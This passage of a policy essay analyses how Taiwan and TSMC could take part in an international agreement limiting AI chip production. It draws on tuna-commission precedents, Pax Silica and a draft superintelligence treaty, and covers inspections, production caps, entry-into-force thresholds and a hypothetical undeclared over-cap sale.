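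The compromise left some inspections involving Taiwan optional. Each member's ships must accept observers authorised by the commission's secretariat. Government inspectors can also board another member's fishing vessels on the high seas, but these inspections apply between a state and Taiwan only if that state notifies the commission. Seven states have done so, including the United States and Japan, according to WCPFC's *High Seas Boarding & Inspection*. China has not, and in 2010 it rejected the view that inspections with Taiwan had to be reciprocal. Chen takes this to mean that a state could inspect Taiwanese vessels without letting Taiwan inspect its own.

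China has also used its veto in a dispute over Taiwan's treatment at another tuna body, the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, where Taiwan has similar status. In 2010 China asked the commission to seat Taiwan after the states and to ban terms such as "Republic of China" from its documents. When the commission refused, China said it would not agree to any formal resolutions at that meeting, although it let less formal recommendations through. Chen found no evidence that China continued to obstruct the commission's work.

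### Why the Indian Ocean tuna commission shut Taiwan out

Taiwan's fleet has taken as much as 40% of the bigeye tuna that longline vessels catch in the Indian Ocean, but the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission has not admitted Taiwan. The commission operates under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Only members of the UN, its agencies or the IAEA can join, and the FAO treats Taiwan as a province of China.

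Taiwan applied for membership in 1999. China said it would accept only a non-governmental group representing Taiwan's fishing interests. From 2001, Taiwanese individuals attended as "invited experts", who do not represent any government. Taiwan applied for a lesser status in 2002, but China objected, mainly because Taiwan would not call itself "Taiwan Province of China".

The other members tried to solve the problem by taking the commission out of the FAO, and in 2006 they agreed on the necessary amendments. But the FAO's director-general refused to circulate them before getting guidance from the FAO's legal committee and council, so the members couldn't adopt them at their next meeting and China never had to vote against the plan.

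In 2005 the commission still asked "Taiwan Province of China" to keep its bigeye tuna catch to 35,000 tonnes a year, but it had no agreement with Taiwan under which it could enforce that limit. If an AI agreement were placed under a UN agency, it could likewise be impossible to enforce its limits on Taiwan, even if most members wanted Taiwan to take part.

### Taking part in Pax Silica without signing

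Pax Silica is a US-led partnership on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The US launched it in December 2025 at a summit with countries including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Taiwan attended at the US's invitation but did not sign the declaration. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said the US didn't want to duplicate its existing economic talks with Taiwan. He also asked for room "to let sensitive conversations unfold on a bilateral basis", Taipei Times reported.

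On 27 January 2026, American and Taiwanese representatives signed a joint statement endorsing the declaration's principles. According to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026), Taiwan was still a "non-signatory participant" at the second summit in June, where Isabel Hou, the deputy minister of digital affairs, represented it. This status lets Taiwanese officials attend and contribute to the discussions. The Stimson Center notes that American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign the declaration later.

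Signing the declaration might not change much, because it is a political statement of aims, such as reducing "excessive dependencies", including on China. It doesn't limit how many chips a member can make or provide for factory inspections. Participating governments were also expected to endorse "pro-growth" AI policies, which is nearly the opposite of agreeing to limits. A related project, PaxPass, could still eventually help screen buyers. It will combine cargo checks with faster customs clearance for trusted shipments, and the United States has committed $50 million to it.

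China doesn't take part in Pax Silica, so it had no say over Taiwan's attendance. Washington could therefore include Taiwan easily, but the same approach wouldn't work for an AI agreement meant to bind China too.

### A clause for chip-producing entities

The fisheries formula fits an AI agreement better than the other two. It creates real duties, and China has accepted it in a body that limits production. The WTO formula gives Taiwan a higher status, but attempts to use it elsewhere have failed. An early draft of the Pacific convention used the WTO's term, "separate customs territory", to define a fishing entity, but negotiators dropped it.

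In plain words, an equivalent clause could say:

1. A chip-producing entity is the public authority that enforces the law at one or more leading-edge fabs where no Party does so.
2. It joins by delivering a written commitment to the depositary, a government that the Parties choose. It must first pass any laws it needs to carry out its duties.
3. It has the same duties as a Party. In this agreement, "members" means both Parties and chip-producing entities.
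4. It takes part in decisions on chip counts, buyers, inspections, production limits and the budget. Only Parties choose the headquarters and director or invite new states.
5. Inspectors work for the agreement's own staff and have the same rights of access in every member's fabs.
6. Either side can take a dispute involving the entity to binding arbitration.
7. The entity can leave on one year's notice.
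8. This clause applies only to this agreement and doesn't affect anyone's position on the entity's legal status.

The first item concerns who controls the fabs, not who has a legal claim to the island. It also makes clear that the entity is Taiwan's government, not TSMC. In the 1990s, Taiwan similarly worried that "fishing entity" might include private fishing companies.

### How the clause would handle the four duties

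The Pacific commission's reporting duties are the easiest for an AI agreement to copy. Its members report their catches every year and keep a register of authorised vessels. Members of an AI agreement could likewise report their chip output, and the agreement's staff could compare Taiwan's exports with other members' imports.

To screen buyers, the members would adopt a shared list of those who are forbidden. Taiwan would have a vote on the list, which it wouldn't have under a side agreement with Washington. TSMC wouldn't have to sell to buyers who aren't on the list, so the United States and Taiwan could keep their own stricter controls.

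The fifth item avoids the fisheries system of separate notifications, which would let each government decide whether to accept inspections with Taiwan. But the Pacific convention entitles every member to have its nationals among the observers. If an AI agreement copied this, Chinese nationals could ask to inspect TSMC. The drafters could let each member refuse particular inspectors, as IAEA agreements generally do, provided it accepted enough others for the work to continue.

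The fisheries rules would work badly for limiting production. Suppose the members have allowed Taiwan to make three million AI processors a quarter and now want to cut this to two million. If dividing output requires consensus, Taiwan can block the cut, and so can the United States on behalf of its cloud companies. The agreement would need to keep the old limit in force until the members replaced it, and let a large majority lower it. With 20 members voting, a three-quarters rule would require 15 votes, so neither China nor Taiwan could block a reduction alone.

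An emergency halt would need a different procedure, because decisions of the Pacific commission normally become binding after 60 days, and a member that voted against one can suspend it by asking for a review. TSMC could make many chips during either delay. The members of an AI agreement would have to agree in advance on what would trigger a halt, and the fabs would have to stop before any review began.

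### Likely objections from Beijing and Taipei

Beijing would probably say again that Taiwan should be an observer, or that China's own ratification would cover the island. The other members could reply that an observer has no duty to stop a fab. They would have a stronger case than they had over tuna, because Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip production is far larger than its share of the Pacific catch ever was. China would also gain a binding limit on the chips TSMC makes for American companies, which it lacks now.

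China might still worry about the precedent, since chips are much more prominent than tuna. The eighth item is meant to address this. The drafters could also use the name "Chinese Taipei", put the whole clause in an annex, and let Taiwan's commitment take effect on the same day as China's ratification or soon after. But if Beijing insisted that only states could vote, the drafters would have to choose between China's membership and Taiwan's consent.

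Taiwan would object that it was taking on the heaviest duties without equal status. Few other members would have to limit an industry so important to their economy, and Taiwan would have no say in choosing the director whose staff entered its fabs. It accepted this kind of inequality for fishing, where much less was at stake. Taiwan might ask for a say in choosing the director, or at least in appointing the chief inspector. The other members would have good reason to agree, because they couldn't replace TSMC's output if Taiwan stayed out.

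Taiwan would also worry about China voting on limits for TSMC. A three-quarters rule would give some protection, but China could persuade other governments to support a cut that hurt Taiwan more than Chinese chipmakers. The Pacific convention lets a member ask a panel of three experts to review a decision that "unjustifiably discriminates" against it. An AI agreement could give Taiwan the same right for ordinary limits, though not for an emergency halt. It could also require any cut to reduce every member's chip output by the same proportion, so that China couldn't vote to cut TSMC's output without cutting its own.

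## A draft AI agreement applied to TSMC

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a full draft of an AI agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts work towards AI far more capable than people. They concede that neither government is worried enough to agree yet, but their rules for chip factories are specific enough to test on TSMC.

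### The articles on chips

The draft bans using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train an AI model, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. An Executive Council governs by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. A technical body coordinates inspections and approves chip transfers, and either country can veto its decisions.

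| Article | Rule |
|---|---|
| I | Only Parties may own or operate AI chips, or the means of making them, that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised |
| V | Parties register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and update the register every 90 days; the technical body must approve each transfer of AI chips |
| VI(1)–(2) | Monitoring follows each AI chip from the fab to a registered data centre; AI chip production halts at any plant without it |
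| VI(4) | Between Parties, officials normally approve sales of AI chips, but chipmaking machines need the council's consensus; for non-Parties, they normally refuse both |
| VI(5) | Other chips made at 28nm or below, and the machines for making them, go to non-Parties only with authorisation and tracking |
| VI(7) | The council may limit the number of AI chips made each year |
| VIII | Research into better AI chips and ways of making them needs monitoring or must stop |
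| X | A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council agrees to an inspection |

These articles cover all four duties. They also add a restriction on research, which could hurt TSMC as much as a cap would. The company keeps its lead by moving to a new process every few years. If the technical body banned research into better processes, TSMC would have to stop developing them, and so would any competitor whose government had joined.

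### Taiwan in the notes and on the website

None of the fifteen articles mentions Taiwan. It appears only in the notes to Article III, which cite the nuclear inspections as a precedent. The notes encourage Taiwan to follow the agreement through "formal arrangements and/or declarations" and to accept inspections. They don't specify which, although a signed arrangement could give inspectors a right of entry that a declaration might not.

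Taipei signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, so the notes are also slightly wrong to describe Taiwan as following it "without having signed it". The nuclear precedent differs in another way, because those inspections rested on existing agreements. The first such agreement for chips would still have to be negotiated, and under this draft China would hold a veto in the meantime.

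*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains almost the same passages on Taiwan but gives China much less power.

| | Paper | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Ordinary decisions | Consensus | Majority |
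| Inspecting a suspected site | Both countries must agree | Majority of the council |
| Chipmaking machines for another Party | Council consensus | Approval after a risk assessment |
| Annual limit on AI chips | Council may set one | None |

Taiwan would be safer under the website version, since China couldn't block a delivery to TSMC alone. But although that version can halt an unmonitored fab, it contains no production cap to limit the output of a monitored one.

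### The text as written, with Taiwan outside

If the United States, China, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea ratified the paper's version and nobody made an arrangement with Taiwan, ASML would need permission to sell TSMC a lithography machine, and officials would normally refuse it. The same would apply to American and Japanese toolmakers. The definition of chipmaking equipment doesn't mention spare parts or servicing, so TSMC might keep its existing lines running for some time.

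South Korean companies would also need authorisation to send high-bandwidth memory to Taiwan for packaging, because the memory probably counts as an advanced chip. Nvidia couldn't easily ship finished processors back to Taiwan for assembly into servers.

Taiwan escaped the ozone treaty's trade ban by not being a "State not party". TSMC couldn't escape these rules the same way, because the draft covers "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". The only way to exempt TSMC would be to accept that Taiwan is inside a Party State, namely China.

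The sales ban applies only when the seller is in a Party, so American companies could apparently keep buying from TSMC if the technical body approved the deliveries. The agreement would therefore cut off the supply of machines to TSMC, the main producer, while the Parties still depended on its chips. Article VI also requires a halt at unmonitored plants but doesn't say who would carry it out, and in Taiwan only Taiwan's government could do so.

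Article XII is the most dangerous part for Taiwan. It allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone working towards superintelligence in violation of the chip rules or several other rules. A fab making ordinary AI processors shouldn't qualify as a target. The article also calls for sanctions first where time allows, and it forbids annexation and permanent occupation. But the other Parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the council reviews afterwards whether it was justified. Because the council decides by consensus, China could probably block a finding against itself. An unmonitored fab in Hsinchu would give Beijing a new legal argument for using force.

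### Wording that would keep TSMC supplied

The drafters could avoid most of this by applying the rules to chip plants instead of governments. They could write, for example, "For the purposes of Articles I, V and VI, Parties shall treat a chip plant as if it were in a Party's territory while the technical body monitors it under a written arrangement with the authority that controls it." A clause like the ozone treaty's for complying non-Parties would have a similar effect for a whole territory.

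A few additions would be necessary:

- An annex, adopted with the agreement, would list TSMC's plants. If the council had to add them later, China could refuse.
- Only the full council could remove a plant from the list, so neither Washington nor Beijing could do it alone.
- Officials would normally approve machines and parts that keep a listed plant at its permitted capacity.
- No Party could use Article XII against a listed plant while inspectors had access to it.
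- Existing supplies would continue for a year while Taiwan passed the necessary laws.

The word "State" needs replacing too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes Taiwan as "a legal order that enacts and enforces its own AI governance instruments". It calls all its cases "jurisdictions" and says the term implies nothing about political status. The draft already uses "jurisdictions" alongside "states" in Article I, so extending that term to the chip articles would be a small change to the text.

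### Why an output threshold would fail

The draft has no conditions for its entry into force, so negotiators would have to add them. One option is to require ratification by every government on a list. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a list of 44, and it has never taken effect because some of them have not ratified.

Taiwan can't be on such a list. If the UN Secretary-General were the depositary, he would refuse Taiwan's ratification and the agreement would never take effect. Another depositary might accept it, but China would first have to approve a text that made Taiwan's ratification a condition for everyone else. In the tuna negotiations, China objected even to a heading that mentioned ratification.

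A threshold based on output looks more neutral because it doesn't name anyone. The Montreal Protocol, for example, needed ratifications from governments accounting for two-thirds of consumption of the controlled chemicals. Suppose an AI agreement needed ratifications from governments accounting for 80% of leading-edge chip output. If Taiwan's share is *s* and every other government ratifies, the Parties have 1 − *s*, which reaches 80% only if *s* is 20% or less.

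Taiwan's share is about 90%, so the Parties could reach at most 10% and the agreement could never take effect, however many governments wanted it. The calculation uses Taiwan's share rather than TSMC's because chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would count towards the American total.

New American fabs will reduce *s*, though probably not by enough. In January 2026 Taiwanese technology companies pledged at least $250 billion for production capacity in the United States, according to Fortune's *U.S. and Taiwan reach a chippy new trade agreement* (2026). Under the same deal, a company with working US fabs could import 1.5 times their output from Taiwan free of tariffs. The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs* reports a calculation by Bernstein analyst Mark Li that this allowance would cover all of TSMC's exports from Taiwan once 40% of its capacity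 was in the United States.

If TSMC moved 40% of its leading-edge capacity there and still made 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, Taiwan's share would be 54%, and the Parties could reach the other 46%. To bring Taiwan's share down to 20%, TSMC would have to move about 78% of that capacity abroad.

The alternative is to count output under inspection, whether or not the government there has ratified. If inspectors cover all production outside Taiwan and a fraction *c* of production in Taiwan, the inspected share is (1 − *s*) + *cs*. If *s* is 90%, the inspected share reaches 80% when *c* is about 78%.

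| Taiwan's share | Most that ratifying governments could hold | Taiwanese output inspectors must cover to reach 80% of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 78% |
| 54% | 46% | 63% |
| 20% | 80% | None |

Taiwan would still have a veto in practice, because inspectors couldn't reach 80% without it, but it could meet the condition by opening its fabs to them, without depositing an instrument of ratification. The agreement should also require ratification by the United States and China. Otherwise inspections in Taiwan alone could bring it into force before the main buyers had accepted any limits.

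The inspection body would have to exist before the agreement did. The nuclear test ban treaty is a precedent, since a preparatory commission runs its monitoring stations even though the treaty isn't in force.

Drafters would also have to decide what to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the most advanced AI chips made up less than 1% of all chips below 7nm. The share has probably grown since then, but a threshold based on the number of chips would still mostly measure phone processors. Counting AI processors, or the wafers used for them, would be more relevant.

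### Could China's ratification cover Taiwan?

Beijing would say that none of this is necessary, because its own ratification would cover Taiwan. Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty "binding upon each party in respect of its entire territory" unless the parties intended something else. If Taiwan is part of China, the agreement would apply to TSMC from the day it took effect.

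But Article 29 doesn't determine which territory belongs to whom, so a government that merely acknowledges Beijing's claim to Taiwan can accept the article and still deny that China's signature binds anyone in Hsinchu.

China doesn't apply treaties automatically even in Hong Kong and Macau. Under the two regions' Basic Laws, Beijing consults the local government and then decides whether each agreement China has joined will apply there. China joined the UN convention on international sales contracts in the 1980s but extended it to Hong Kong only in 2022. The covenant on civil and political rights applies in Hong Kong although China has never ratified it. These arrangements work because the local governments that carry out the treaties are under Beijing's authority, and the government in Taipei is not.

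Public health is a closer comparison. In 2007 China declared that the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks applied to its whole territory, including "Taiwan Province". Two years later the organisation set up a direct contact point in Taipei anyway, because the officials with the information were there.

The draft would put China in the same position. As the Party responsible for Taiwan, it would have to register the island's data centres, give access to a fab within 24 hours of a council decision and answer for any output above the cap. China can't do any of this, and it might reasonably prefer not to be responsible for a company it doesn't control.

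Taipei would refuse because admitting inspectors on Beijing's authority would concede that Beijing governs Taiwan, and would mean accepting limits from a government Taiwan's voters didn't elect. It would also have reason to refuse because of the withdrawal clause, which requires a Party that leaves to remove its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or make it permanently unusable. If Taiwan counted as Chinese territory, Beijing's withdrawal could require TSMC to dismantle its fabs there.

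The United States would probably refuse too. It takes no position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and this arrangement would force it to take one. The arrangement would also make China the government responsible for most of the world's leading-edge chips, in an agreement meant to reassure each country about the other's AI.

The negotiators might work around the disagreement by letting China declare that its ratification covers its entire territory, while a separate arrangement with Taiwan sets the duties at TSMC. The other Parties could record that they take no position on the declaration. Governments dealing with Taiwan would need a similar disclaimer, because concluding a treaty with it can imply recognition. USALI's *Talking Points*, from a law institute at New York University, notes that lawyers dispute whether a modern trade agreement does so. An arrangement signed by the technical body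 would carry less risk than one signed by a government.

### One sale above the cap

Suppose again that TSMC is allowed to make one million AI processors a quarter but makes 1.2 million and sells the extra 200,000 to an American cloud company. This time, the draft's council sets the limit.

TSMC could hide the whole excess by overstating how many of its dies were defective. If 75% of the dies worked but TSMC reported 62.5%, wafers that produced 1.2 million processors would appear to have produced one million.

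The chips would be harder to hide in the United States. If each were about as powerful as an H100, the buyer would have to split them among 12,500 unconnected sites to stay below the registration limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 200,000 would use about 20 times as much power. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside came from this quarter's excess or last year's lawful production, so someone has to compare the fab's true output with the data centre registers.

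The table shows what each route would add at the Taiwanese end.

| Route | Who would detect the excess | Who could stop it | What China could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign direct product rule | Probably nobody; a sale to an American company needs no licence | Washington, with a different rule for American buyers | Nothing at the fab |
| Taiwan's current export law | Taiwanese officials, if they check TSMC's records | Taiwanese customs, if there is an export quota | Nothing at the fab |
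| Side agreement with Washington | Taiwanese officials, who report to Washington | Taiwan, under a new law; Washington can press it | Whatever Washington passes on |
| Taiwan's unilateral declaration | Taiwanese officials and any reviewers they invite | Taiwan, under a new law | Published figures |
| Inspections on the nuclear model | International inspectors | Taiwan; the inspectors can only report | The inspection body's findings |
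| Clause for chip-producing entities | The agreement's inspectors | Taiwan, which owes the duty to every member | The same findings as other members |
| China's ratification alone | Nobody at the fab | Nobody at the fab | Nothing at the fab |

Whichever route the drafters choose, only Taiwan's government can stop the fab. The United States can stop the purchase, and as a Party it would have to refuse chips that the technical body hadn't approved. But the buyer is an American company, and the draft gives the United States ways to protect it. The United States could block a special inspection of the buyer, or a finding that it had itself broken the agreement, because both need consensus. Under the website version, a majority of the council could overrule the United States.

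China would have an unusually strong response, because the technical body has to approve each transfer of AI chips and China can veto its decisions. Beijing could apparently stop the 200,000 processors from reaching the data centre. But it could also veto TSMC's lawful sales, and neither Taipei nor Washington would accept that. Restricting the veto to shipments above the cap would again require a reliable count at the fab.

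China would get that count under the paper version, which requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it learns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and China threatens war unless the United States slows its AI development. The two governments agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States. China would then want its own evidence of how many processors American companies were getting from TSMC.

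### Other proposals and the problem of including China

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for limiting or verifying AI development. By their classification, two include caps on chip production and three include fab inspections, but none includes both. They classify the draft by Scher and colleagues as one with a cap, although Scher and colleagues also ask Taiwan, in the draft's notes, to admit inspectors. Inspections are needed to detect the false defect rate, but the extra 200,000 chips would be illegal only if the agreement also capped production.

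Koopmanschap and Barten also consider it feasible to halt production, because so few factories make the important parts. They are right about the technical feasibility, but they deliberately leave out legal and sovereignty problems, which they acknowledge "may bind earlier than technical limits". At TSMC these problems almost certainly would bind earlier, since the fabs are easy to find and the difficulty is establishing who has the authority to close them.

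Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny advanced chips to countries without approved AI safety rules. He says it needs five producers to participate: Taiwan, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He would start with a shared registry where six companies, including TSMC and Nvidia, could report chip transfers. TSMC could do this without Taiwan ratifying anything, but its reports would need outside checks, and a registry doesn't limit production.

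Belfield doubts that China would join the international agency behind such an agreement. He cites hostility between the US and China, Beijing's objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely. Taiwan's participation would then be much easier to arrange, as it was for Pax Silica. But the agreement couldn't limit China's AI development, and its members would have less reason to accept a cap on the chips they buy from TSMC.

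Scher and colleagues respond to doubts about political will by arguing that leaders who understood the danger of extinction would act. Understanding the danger might persuade Beijing to tolerate inspectors at TSMC, as it has tolerated nuclear inspectors in Taiwan for decades. It is less likely to reassure Taipei, which would be giving a government that claims its territory a veto over its largest industry. The draft proceeds in stages, beginning with trust-building between Washington and Beijing. If the two governments tested production monitoring only at their own fabs, the tests would cover at most a tenth of leading-edge output. Taiwan would have to join well before the final agreement for the trials to show whether monitoring works where most leading-edge chips are made.
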